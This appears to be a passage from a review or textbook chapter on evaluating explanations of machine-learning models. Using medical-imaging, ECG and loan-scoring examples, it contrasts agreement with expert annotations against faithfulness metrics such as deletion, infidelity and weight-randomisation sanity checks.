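The hit rate is the share of cases in which the brightest point of the map lies inside the expert's region. It uses only that point, so it needs no threshold. It is also less strict, since the map need not show the full extent of the disease.

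Rank correlation also needs no threshold, and it works for lists of features as well as images. With $n$ features and no ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the expert's rank for feature $i$ and its rank in the explanation. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. In the loan formula used earlier, debt contributes most, then missed payments, then short employment. A credit officer who would put missed payments first and debt second differs by one place on two features, so $\rho$ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The explanation describes the formula exactly and still gets a middling score, because the officer would have weighted the features differently.

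### Heartbeat recordings and the treatment of attribution values

The score can also depend on how researchers process the attributions before comparing them with the expert's marks. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026) studied a technique that converts the twelve traces of a standard ECG into a path through a three-dimensional model of the heart. Two experts marked the important stretches of 20 recordings, half of them normal, without seeing the diagnosis or the model's prediction. The researchers computed feature attributions for a model that classifies ECGs as normal or abnormal, then projected them onto the path. The projected attributions had an average Dice score of 0.56 with the experts' marks, compared with 0.47 for attributions on the original traces.

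Both figures are best cases, because Dobiczek and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, four attribution methods and three ways of processing the values, then kept the combination with the highest Dice. They chose it using the same 20 recordings as the reported results, so new recordings would probably give lower scores. *XBench* (2025), a comparison of vision-language models on chest X-rays, gives Dice at both a fixed and an optimised threshold, so readers can see how much tuning raises the score.

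The processing matters because attributions have signs. In this study, a positive value is evidence that the heart is abnormal and a negative one that it is normal. Suppose three moments in an abnormal recording have the values −0.8, 0.1 and 0.6. Taking absolute values gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, which makes the first moment the most important. Keeping only positive values gives 0, 0.1 and 0.6. Rescaling the original values to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0.64 and 1, which makes the first moment the least important and puts the second well above many possible thresholds.

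The results varied accordingly. For each entry in this table, the researchers used whichever attribution method gave the highest Dice:

| Attributions | Measure | Absolute | Positive only | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected onto the 3D path | IoU | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| | Rank correlation | −0.07 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| On the original traces | IoU | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

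Absolute values worked best for the original traces and worst for the projected ones. Within each row, the model and the experts' marks were the same, so the differences come entirely from how the researchers prepared the attributions.

The rank correlations also indicate much weaker agreement than the Dice scores. Attributions from another model, trained directly on the three-dimensional paths, had a Dice score of 0.49 but a rank correlation of only 0.03. When experts mark long stretches, even an uninformative explanation can have a high Dice score. If they mark 40% of a recording, an explanation that highlights the whole recording scores 0.57.

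Dobiczek and colleagues found a higher Dice score for the projected attributions when the model's prediction differed from the diagnosis (0.57) than when it matched (0.50). They suggest that the attributions locate the right part of the heartbeat even when the prediction is wrong, which would make them useful for finding faults. Before scoring, however, they had reversed the signs for normal recordings so that positive values always supported the correct diagnosis. When the prediction was wrong, they were therefore scoring the evidence against it. That evidence may match the experts' marks well, but it does not explain why the model made the mistake.

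### How closely radiologists match one another

A score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what a second expert would score. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, and three others outlined the same findings separately. The researchers compared both the second group's outlines and the saliency maps with the first group's outlines.

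They tested seven saliency methods. GradCAM generally did best, but its average IoU was 27% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% below. It did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings, perhaps because it computes a 14 by 14 grid and stretches it over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. The image classifiers they used are now several years old, but researchers still use the annotations.

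The radiologists' own overlap was modest, with a best average IoU of 0.72, for an enlarged heart. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, GradCAM's IoU was 56% higher than theirs. Doctors use discretion in drawing the edges of such a finding, so two careful outlines can overlap poorly. The higher IoU therefore does not show that GradCAM located the disease better than radiologists do. GradCAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding.

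*SHAMSUL* (Alam, Hollmén and colleagues, 2023) used the same annotations to compare four methods and also found low overlaps. The highest average IoU for any finding was 0.225 with LIME, 0.301 with Shapley values and 0.234 with GradCAM. Two ways of judging plausibility favoured different methods. GradCAM did best overall on IoU, but when the researchers inspected selected maps by eye, they thought LIME's made the most medical sense.

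Researchers can also record where experts look. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used eye-tracking data from five radiologists who had each read the same 91 chest X-rays. They correlated each radiologist's gaze with the average gaze of the other four to set an upper reference point for the saliency maps. As a baseline, they shaded in the area around the lungs, which requires no knowledge of the disease or the model.

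| Compared with radiologists' gaze | Correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.632 | 0.028 |
| Shading over the lungs | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| Best GradCAM map | 0.437 | 0.029 |

The shading scored as high as the radiologists did, because everyone who reads a chest X-ray looks mostly at the lungs. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each map's correlation with the average gaze across all the X-rays. The shading then scored well below the radiologists, and the best GradCAM map equalled them. They conclude that saliency maps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is. This is true on this measure, but the radiologists scored only 0.028, so their gazes hardly resembled one another once the correction had removed their common habits. On a second corrected measure, where 0.5 is chance, the radiologists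 scored 0.558 and GradCAM 0.529.

Looking at an area is also different from giving it as a reason, since radiologists have to check areas that turn out to be healthy. The GradCAM maps that best matched the radiologists did not explain any particular diagnosis, because they combined the maps for all fourteen of the model's labels, including diseases it predicted were absent. Restricting the map with the uncorrected score of 0.437 to labels the model predicted were present reduced its score to 0.252.

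### When a faithful explanation scores badly

A low score does not show whether the model, the saliency map or both are at fault. Saporta and colleagues point out that the model may have relied on the wrong part of the image, in which case a faithful map should miss the disease. Or the model may have used the right part and the map may be inaccurate. The researchers worry most that someone might reject a sound model because of a bad map.

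*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the wrong explanation scores higher than the correct one. In a hypothetical set of X-rays, every image with a fracture carries the marker "R" and every image without one carries "L". A model learns to read the markers and ignores the bones. One explanation method correctly highlights the marker, while another highlights bones at random and sometimes lands on a fracture. The random method scores higher when the maps are compared with radiologists' outlines. A radiologist who inspected the maps might well prefer it too, since bones are a sensible place to look for a fracture.

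Their own model avoids some of this uncertainty. It divides an X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch separately and averages the scores, so the patch scores show exactly how much each part of the image contributed. On the annotations from Saporta and colleagues, the brightest point of these maps fell within the radiologists' region 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GradCAM on a conventional model and 81.4% for a radiologist. Some of the gap between the maps and the radiologist may come from the coarse patches, but because the maps show the model's evidence almost exactly, some must come from the model finding evidence where a radiologist would not point. With an enlarged heart, for example, radiologists tend to outline the whole organ, whereas a model may need only its edges.

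The comparison with GradCAM also depends on which cases are included. Where both the radiologist and the map had marked something, GradCAM had a higher average IoU than Wienholt and colleagues' own model (0.227 compared with 0.164). When they included cases in which only one of the two had marked anything, which automatically score zero, their model scored slightly higher (0.056 compared with 0.052).

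A map that looks right might still be useful if it tended to accompany correct decisions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this by measuring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For the findings that one of their models reported at the hospital where it was trained, this measure separated correct from false findings with an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing, while the model's own confidence reached 0.65. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the measure rose to 0.62, but confidence still did better. Maps for wrong findings can therefore look as anatomically sensible as maps for correct ones, although a more precise check, such as comparison with a radiologist's outline, might still separate them.

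*QUACKIE* (2020), a benchmark for text explanations, describes evaluation against human annotations as biased towards plausibility "by construction". This also applies to Dice coefficients and rank correlations. Software can calculate them for thousands of cases, but they still measure how closely explanations agree with experts, not how faithful they are to the model.

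## Quantitative metrics and what they measure

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to compare it with the model. They usually change something, such as an input feature or the model's weights, and check whether the output or the explanation changes as it should. Software can run these tests without an expert.

Of the 41 groups of metrics in the catalogue by Dembinsky and colleagues, 21 measure faithfulness at least in part. The largest group, with versions proposed in 119 publications, compares explanations with an answer fixed in advance. Another 75 publications proposed ways of removing features in order of importance, but only five proposed randomising the model's weights. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so most can only rank explanations or compare them with a baseline.

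Researchers have not always measured faithfulness. Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 58% reported some quantitative evaluation. Most of those papers covered only one or two of the review's twelve properties of a good explanation, and when a paper covered just one, it was often plausibility.

### Deletion and insertion

If debt contributed most to an applicant's risk score, replacing the debt figure should lower the score more than replacing any other feature. The deletion test extends this reasoning to the whole explanation. Software replaces features with reference values one at a time, starting with the feature the explanation ranks highest, and records the score after each step. If the order is right, the score falls early and the area under the curve is small:

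$$\text{deletion area}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)})+f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $f$ is the model's score, $x^{(0)}$ is the original input and $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ replacements. The table applies the test to the loan formula used earlier (0.5 × debt + 0.3 × missed payments + 0.2 × short employment), for an applicant with a value of 1 for all three features.

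| Reference applicant | Order of removal | Score at each step | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on every feature | Debt, missed payments, employment | 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.40 |
| 0 on every feature | Employment, missed payments, debt | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.60 |
| Debt of 1, otherwise 0 | Debt, missed payments, employment | 1.0, 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Debt of 1, otherwise 0 | Employment, missed payments, debt | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.68 |

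If the reference value is 0 for every feature, the order that starts with debt scores better, as it should for these weights. But if the reference applicant also has a debt of 1, replacing the debt figure changes nothing, and the reverse order scores better.

All four rows use the same model and applicant, but changing the reference changed the question. With the first reference, the question is why this applicant scores higher than someone with no problems. With the second, it is why the applicant scores higher than someone with the same debt and no other problems, so debt cannot be part of the answer. The Shapley values for the second comparison are 0.3 for missed payments, 0.2 for employment and 0 for debt. Removing features in that order gives an area of 0.65, which is better than either order in the table. The original explanation still correctly answers the first question.

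Researchers need to report the reference value for a deletion score, as they do for an attribution, and should use the same value for both. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that tabular data rarely offer a neutral one. For example, a lender can infer something about an applicant from either an income of 0 or an average income.

The insertion test instead starts from the reference and restores the features, most important first, so a larger area is better. The two tests always agree for the loan formula, because the contributions add up, but they can favour different explanations when features interact. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value. The version that fills in absent features with zeros had the best average deletion score, although the scores overlapped considerably. The version with the best insertion score fills them in from records for which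 the model's output falls within a chosen range.

Their deletion metric tracks the model's uncertainty instead of its score:

$$1-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{H(x^{(k)})-H(x^{(0)})}{H(x^{(d)})-H(x^{(0)})}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the prediction, which is 0 when the model gives one outcome a probability of 1 and highest when it gives two outcomes equal probability. This version of the metric is undefined if the entropy is the same after all the removals as it was before. For example, if we read the loan scores as probabilities of default, scores of 1.0 and 0 both have an entropy of 0, so the denominator is 0.

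Some attributions measure how sensitive the score is to a small change in each feature, rather than how much each feature contributes to the score. For an applicant with no debt, the loan formula is still most sensitive to debt, but the deletion test has no effect because it replaces a debt figure of 0 with 0. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue that researchers should not apply the deletion test to such attributions, because they are not meant to measure contributions.

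Deletion also gives misleading results when the model has more evidence than it needs. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with either heavy debt or missed payments, and an applicant has both. Replacing the debt figure doesn't change the decision, although the debt alone would have been enough for a refusal. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in images that contain several informative regions. The paper also compares two saliency maps for one image, one focused and the other covering much more than the model needed. The two had almost the same insertion and deletion scores, so the paper proposes a metric that subtracts a penalty for the size of the highlighted area.

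### Inputs unlike the training data

Replacing a feature can produce an input that rarely occurs, such as an applicant who has missed several payments but never borrowed money. The loan formula gives a sensible answer for any combination of numbers, but a model trained on past applicants had no such examples to learn from. Its score may therefore change because the combination is unusual rather than because debt mattered.

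Wang and Wang showed how much this can distort the deletion test. They removed pixels from photographs and recorded how quickly an image classifier's score fell. Removing pixels at random initially lowered the score faster than removing those GradCAM ranked highest, so by the test's logic a random explanation was better than GradCAM.

The likely reason is that random removal leaves specks across the picture, while GradCAM's pixels form connected patches. To separate the two effects, Wang and Wang used GradCAM to choose a region and then removed random pixels within it. The score fell faster than with random removal or GradCAM alone, so both the importance of the pixels and the speckled pattern lowered it. The effect of the pattern gives an unfair advantage to explanation methods whose top pixels are scattered, and in their comparison these methods consistently beat those that highlight patches.

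Nauta and colleagues describe studies that try to make the altered inputs more realistic by filling the removed parts with values from real data or content from a generative model. They also cite a finding that the shape of the removed area can reveal the right answer, as a bird-shaped hole in a photograph would.

In *DocXEval*, a comparison of explanation methods for software that reads documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) chose their reference by experiment. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the features at random with each candidate reference and kept the one that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that every candidate removes information, so any extra damage probably comes from the input being unusual. That is sensible, but a reference that leaves some of the information in place would also do little damage.

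### Removing features and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy in 2018, known as ROAR. Researchers remove the features an explanation method ranks highest from every example in the dataset, train a new model on what is left, and measure the loss of accuracy:

$$\text{loss}_k=\text{accuracy}(f,D)-\text{accuracy}(f_k,D_k)$$

$D$ is the original data, $D_k$ is the data without the top $k$ per cent of features, and $f_k$ is the model trained on $D_k$. Because $f_k$ is trained on inputs with gaps, such inputs are no longer outside its training distribution. A large loss in performance, compared with the loss from removing features at random, suggests that the method found useful information.

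But the score now describes the retrained model rather than the original. Suppose a bank's records contain both total debt and monthly repayments, and the original model uses only total debt. After researchers remove total debt, the new model can learn from repayments and lose almost no accuracy. A correct explanation of the original model would score badly. Singh and colleagues add that retraining takes a lot of computation and gives a result only for the whole dataset, so it cannot show whether the explanation in a particular refusal letter is faithful.

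### Infidelity

Deletion tests only the order of the features. Infidelity also tests the size of each contribution, by using the explanation to predict how far the score will move:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a set the researchers choose, and $\phi$ is the attribution per unit of each feature. The first term is the fall in score predicted by the explanation, and the second is the actual fall. The metric is the average squared difference between them, so 0 is a perfect result.

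For the loan applicant, let each change set one of the three features to 0, with equal probability. The table compares the correct attribution with two wrong ones:

| Attribution (debt, missed payments, employment) | Deletion area | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Every value doubled: 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.127 |
| First two values swapped: 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.027 |

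Deletion gives the doubled attribution the same score as the correct one because both put the features in the same order. Infidelity ranks the doubled attribution last, behind one that puts the features in the wrong order. Both calculations are correct, and which error is worse depends on how the explanation is used. A refusal letter that lists reasons without numbers needs the right order, but a developer estimating the effect of a data error needs the right sizes.

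Infidelity also depends on the changes researchers choose. If they changed only short employment, the swapped attribution would get a perfect score. A related metric, faithfulness correlation, removes random groups of features and calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the model's score. Doubling every contribution does not affect a correlation, so the doubled attribution would get a perfect result on this metric.

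### Sensitivity, contrastivity and sparsity

An applicant whose debt changes by a few euros should not get a completely different explanation. Perturbation sensitivity measures how far the attribution moves when the input changes slightly, relative to the movement in the score. Contrastivity does the same for a change big enough to reverse the decision. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues define them as

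$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\lVert\phi(x+\epsilon)-\phi(x)\rVert_2}{|f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)|+\delta}\qquad \text{contrastivity}=\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2}{|f(x)-f(x')|+\delta}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the slight change, $x'$ is an input on the other side of the cut-off and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The two formulas are the same apart from the second input, yet a low value is better for sensitivity and a high one for contrastivity.

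A false explanation can score well on either metric. Ignoring $\delta$, the correct attribution for the loan formula scores 1 on both metrics when only debt changes. If a bank gave every applicant the same attribution, sensitivity would be 0, the best possible score. If it doubled every contribution, contrastivity would rise to 2, better than the correct attribution can score. Some models also change their output abruptly, for example when debt crosses a limit, and a faithful explanation should then change abruptly too.

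Doing well on contrastivity can mean doing badly on sensitivity, and vice versa. Of the eight versions of the Shapley value, the one with the best insertion score came first on contrastivity and last on sensitivity. The reverse was true of a version that fills in absent features with values drawn uniformly from a fixed range.

Sparsity measures how far an attribution concentrates on a few features:

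$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{\lVert\phi\rVert_1}{\lVert\phi\rVert_2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the absolute contributions, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. The lowest value, 1, means that a single feature makes the whole contribution. The correct attribution for the loan applicant has a value of 1.62, and three equal contributions would have 1.73. An attribution that assigned the whole score to short employment would be wrong but would still have the ideal value of 1. Conciseness is useful in a letter with room for four reasons, but it doesn't measure faithfulness.

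### Randomising the model

Apart from retraining, the metrics so far leave the model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) altered the model and checked whether the explanations changed. If someone replaced the loan formula's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, a faithful explanation would have to put short employment first. An explanation that stayed the same could not have depended on the weights.

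They worked with neural networks that classify images. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and produced a new saliency map at each stage. They then compared each map with the original, for example by rank correlation:

$$s=\rho\bigl(E(f,x),\,E(f_{\text{random}},x)\bigr)$$

$E(f,x)$ is the map for model $f$ and input $x$. A value of $s$ near 1 means the map hardly depends on what the model learned.

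When researchers randomised a network's weights, maps based on simple gradients changed, and so did GradCAM's. Maps from Guided BackProp, which discards negative signals as it traces the output back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image. The outline of a bird remained visible in its map after the researchers had randomised several layers. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high if they ignored the signs of the values, but fell to about zero if they included them. Whether the method passes this test therefore depends on how researchers process the map.

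In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data. The networks memorised the random labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp's map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise it. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. Its output looked much like some of the saliency maps, so an expert might approve of such a map even if it showed only outlines and nothing about what the network had learned.

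Nauta and colleagues point out that passing these checks is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. An explanation made of fresh random numbers would pass because it would change every time. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) concludes from a low similarity score that its highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the score shows only that the map depends on the weights.

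Failing a sanity check is also inconclusive, because the result can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that combine two objects, only one of which determines the label, so a correct map must highlight that object. Guided BackProp passed this version. It was also among the best methods in Wang and Wang's deletion tests, which favored scattered pixels. Someone choosing an explanation method could find published support for both using and rejecting Guided BackProp.

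### Models with known reasons

The most direct test of an explanation method is to apply it to a model whose workings are already known. The loan formula is one example. If a method returned anything other than 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for our applicant, with a reference of 0, it would be wrong, and no one would need to delete anything to find out. Researchers can report the error as the average squared difference between the attribution and the true contributions:

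$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\phi_i-\phi_i^{*})^2$$

where $\phi_i^{*}$ is the true contribution of feature $i$. The weakness is that a method may work on a simple formula and fail on a large network.

For a complex model, researchers can instead build a dataset in which a known rule determines the class. Nauta and colleagues describe a set of artificial flower pictures in which only the colour of one part distinguishes the classes. If the model has learned the rule, a faithful saliency map should highlight that part. High accuracy is the usual evidence that the model has learned the rule, but it is not enough if anything else in the pictures also predicts the class.

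Models whose workings are known can also expose faults in metrics. Wang and Wang trained a simple linear classifier on handwritten digits, then increased the weights for the top left pixel by the same amount for every digit. The predictions did not change and accuracy remained 79.51%, but the explanation's hit rate, measured against a box around each digit, fell from 100% to 0%. The explanation was exact both times, so its score fell because it correctly reported an odd feature of the model.

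Many of the 119 publications in the catalogue's largest group score explanations against answers from human annotators instead of a planted rule. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that such scores tend to reflect plausibility, so readers need to check where the "correct" answers came from.

### When faithfulness metrics disagree

The correct explanation for a real model's decision is rarely known, so researchers often calculate several metrics and see whether they agree. Saifullah and colleagues did this with 13 explanation methods, 17 metrics, 8 datasets and 4 models that classify documents, label the entries on forms and receipts, or answer questions about a page. They ranked the explanation methods by each metric and calculated the correlations between the rankings.

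Five faithfulness metrics agreed strongly: two variants of deletion, a correlation based on removing one feature at a time, the faithfulness correlation described above, and sufficiency, which works like insertion. Infidelity and a metric called monotonicity did not correlate with the others.

Monotonicity tests whether the model's score rises as features are added from the least to the most important. It equals 1 if the score rises at every step and 0 otherwise, so one small dip gives the same result as complete disorder. Saifullah and colleagues found that most explanations got 0. Infidelity gave nearly the same value to almost every explanation method. They calculated it by adding noise to the raw inputs, whereas for the other faithfulness metrics they replaced whole words or image patches. Saifullah and colleagues considered both monotonicity and infidelity unreliable for their purposes.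 That is fair for these versions, but infidelity might have done better with different changes to the inputs.

The agreement among the other five is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them replace words and patches with the same reference values and record the same model's output. An unsuitable reference would therefore affect all five.

Some explanation methods have a further advantage because of how they work. Feature ablation removes one feature and reports the resulting change in the output as that feature's contribution. One of the five metrics also removes one feature, then correlates the change in the output with the reported contribution. The two procedures are almost identical and used the same reference values, so feature ablation unsurprisingly did very well on this metric. Occlusion, which the paper recommends as the most faithful method overall, also works by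 removing parts of the input.

Even explanation methods with good average scores disagreed about the same model. Integrated Gradients and a method based on the model's attention weights both came in the top four for faithfulness. But when they ranked the features that mattered most for classifying scanned documents, up to 80% of the attention method's top features were parts of the image, while most of Integrated Gradients' were text. A developer deciding whether the model could do without images would reach opposite conclusions depending on the method.

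### Advantages over experts, and the limits of a high score

Metrics are still more repeatable and faster than expert ratings. Software returns the same score every time if the model, data, settings and any random choices are the same. In the document study, metrics that remove features in order took about three seconds per document and most others took about half a second or less, so scoring a thousand documents would take under an hour. A panel of specialists could not rate that many explanations with consistent attention.

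The most important advantage of quantitative metrics is that they can test the model directly. With the hypothetical X-ray model that reads the marker "R" instead of the bones, software can show that the prediction changes when the marker is covered but not when the bones are.

A high score still does not prove that an explanation is faithful, partly because developers can aim for it. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Many methods for producing counterfactuals search for the smallest change that reverses a decision, so they will score well on a metric based on the size of that change. Singh and colleagues trained software to produce saliency maps that maximise an approximation of their own metric. The resulting maps may be good, but a high score on that metric is not independent evidence of their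 quality.

Nauta and colleagues cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that, for any classifier, one can construct another with the same outputs on all the data but arbitrarily different saliency maps. Checking that an explanation reproduces the model's outputs therefore cannot establish that it reflects how the model produces them.

Wang and Wang advise researchers not to claim that explanations of neural networks are faithful until someone finds a way to establish it. A narrower claim that states its test seems defensible. For the loan applicant, a bank could report that replacing debt with 0 lowered the risk score by 0.5, more than replacing either of the other features. Anyone with access to the model could check that, and it would be true whether or not a credit officer thought debt was a good reason to refuse the loan.

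## What agreement with expert intuition does and does not show

Suppose a credit officer reads that debt raised an applicant's risk score more than anything else, and approves of that reason. The bank would like to conclude that its model is sound. People seldom write out the argument for that conclusion, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Experts know the right reasons for this kind of decision.
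2. The explanation reports the model's reasons.
3. The reasons in the explanation match the experts' reasons.
4. Therefore the model decides for the right reasons, and will do so on new cases.

Asking experts to review explanations tests only whether the reasons match. The bank needs other evidence for everything else in the argument.

### Whether experts know the right reasons

People can be good at a job and still misjudge which evidence matters. In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, Yang and Thompson (2016) asked 34 experienced nurses and 63 student nurses to each assess 25 patients from real hospital records for the risk of sudden deterioration. For each nurse, the researchers correlated each of five vital signs with the nurse's judgements, took the absolute values and rescaled them to add up to 1. They did the same with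 the patients' actual outcomes, counting a patient as at risk if they had gone into intensive care, needed resuscitation or died.

| Vital sign | Median weight in nurses' judgements | Weight in patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Respiration rate | 0.275 | 0.320 |
| Heart rate | 0.265 | 0.248 |
| Consciousness | 0.245 | 0.301 |
| Temperature | 0.149 | 0.052 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.057 | 0.079 |

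The nurses relied most on the three signs with the strongest link to outcomes, so their opinions were useful. But they gave temperature almost three times the weight it should have had. Experience made little difference. When the researchers presented the same cases on a patient simulator, temperature had a weight of 0.148 for experienced nurses and 0.167 for students. If one model used the weights in the right-hand column and another copied the nurses, and we scored both by rank correlation with the nurses' weights, the copy would score 1 and the model with the better weights only 0.8.

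Experts may also disagree about what the right reasons are. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared eight-factor scoring guide to rate 360 language model replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a measure where 1 is perfect, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

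In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent account of their ratings. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. They were rating replies rather than explanations, but the same problem applies to explanations. An explanation that satisfies one of them could fail by another's standard, and their average rating would reflect a view that none of them holds.

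### Whether the explanation gives the model's reasons

Metrics such as deletion provide some evidence that an explanation reports the model's reasons, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes faithfulness as an "open validation problem" in late 2026.

People can also misread an accurate explanation. In a second paper from 2020, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg examined text classifiers in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually call the highlights faithful because the predictor had no other input. But training could produce a selector that encodes the answer in the position of the highlights, for example by highlighting words near the start of a good review and near the end of a bad one.

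To check for this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another program to guess the classifier's decision from the positions alone. On film reviews, it guessed correctly 69% of the time for one classifier and 54% for another, compared with 50% by chance. These results show that nothing prevented the predictor from using the positions, but they don't prove that it did.

Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a review whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. An expert would approve of "disappointed", which was the predictor's only input, but the outcome depended on "Iran".

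In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) divide an explanation into evidence from the model and an interpretation that gives the evidence meaning. The interpretation can be wrong even when the evidence is exact. For example, they note that a model could distinguish zebras from salmon by their bodies or by their surroundings. A coarse saliency map centred on a salmon in a river fits both interpretations, but most people would probably assume that the model had recognised the fish.

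### What a match leaves open

Experts may approve of a feature without knowing how the model used it. A refusal letter that lists "time in current job" would satisfy a credit officer who considers short employment risky, even if the model had counted a long time in the job against the applicant.

Experts who have already seen the model's answer may also be too generous. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians rated further information about a patient as more supportive of their own initial diagnosis when they had received diagnostic suggestions. The difference was only about 0.4 points on a 0–10 scale, and the researchers had expected the opposite.

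Generalizing from expert approval to new cases is harder to justify, because experts approve only the explanations they see, and the model may rely on other features for other applicants. Even a perfect explanation of an accurate model would not establish what produces the outcomes in the world, according to Oh and Jin (2026) in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Researchers check accuracy against outcomes and faithfulness against the model, and neither check tests what causes those outcomes.

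Suppose a bank's model relies on missed payments, the explanation correctly reports this, and the model predicts defaults well. Missed payments might still not cause defaults, because losing a job could lead to both. Oh and Jin accept that this doesn't matter if the bank only wants predictions. But it could matter once conditions change. For example, if the bank started sending payment reminders, customers might miss fewer payments and still default just as often.

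Oh and Jin think the missing evidence has to come from outside, for example from independent theory or from experiments on the phenomenon. Expert knowledge can help if it rests on such evidence, but an expert's sense that a reason is familiar does not help.

### Four combinations of faithfulness and agreement

An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, and an expert can agree or disagree with it:

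| | Expert agrees | Expert disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | The model used reasons the expert accepts, at least in this case | The model used reasons the expert rejects, so the model or the expert is wrong |
| Unfaithful explanation | The expert learns nothing about the model and may trust a bad one | The expert learns nothing about the model and may reject a good one |

Experts can see that an explanation disagrees with their intuition, but not why. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, mentions two possible causes: the model may process information badly, or the explanation method may be at fault. A third is that the expert is wrong, as the nurses were about temperature. More than one of these can be true at once.

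Wang and Wang show how easily people could blame an explanation method for a difference in the model. They took an image classifier with random, untrained weights, which identified about 0.1% of ordinary photographs correctly. They then altered the photographs, too slightly for a person to notice, until it identified 99.96% correctly. A trained version of the same network identified 72% of the original photographs correctly. GradCAM's saliency maps neatly covered the objects for the trained network but not for the untrained one. The two networks reach their answers in different ways, so a faithful method should produce different maps, but someone comparing the maps by eye might conclude that GradCAM had failed on the untrained network.

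When experts disagree with an explanation, it makes sense to check the explanation first. If changing the supposedly important feature barely affects the model's score, the explanation is probably wrong, although this can also happen when other features contain the same information. If the explanation passes this test, the next step is to check whether the feature predicts outcomes in new data, as with the profitability ratio that the credit analysts ignored.

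### How far approval should change a belief

A calculation shows how much depends on faithfulness. Say that we initially think there is a 50% chance that a model uses sound reasons. With a faithful explanation method, experts approve 90% of explanations from sound models and 20% from unsound ones. If they approve an explanation, the probability that the model is sound becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2}\approx0.82$$

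Now suppose the method ignores the model and produces sensible-looking reasons. Experts approve 90% of its explanations whether the model is sound or not, so their approval leaves the probability that the model is sound at 50%. If we consider both kinds of method equally likely, the probability that experts will approve an explanation from an unsound model is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. Their approval then raises the probability that the model is sound to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.55), or 62%.

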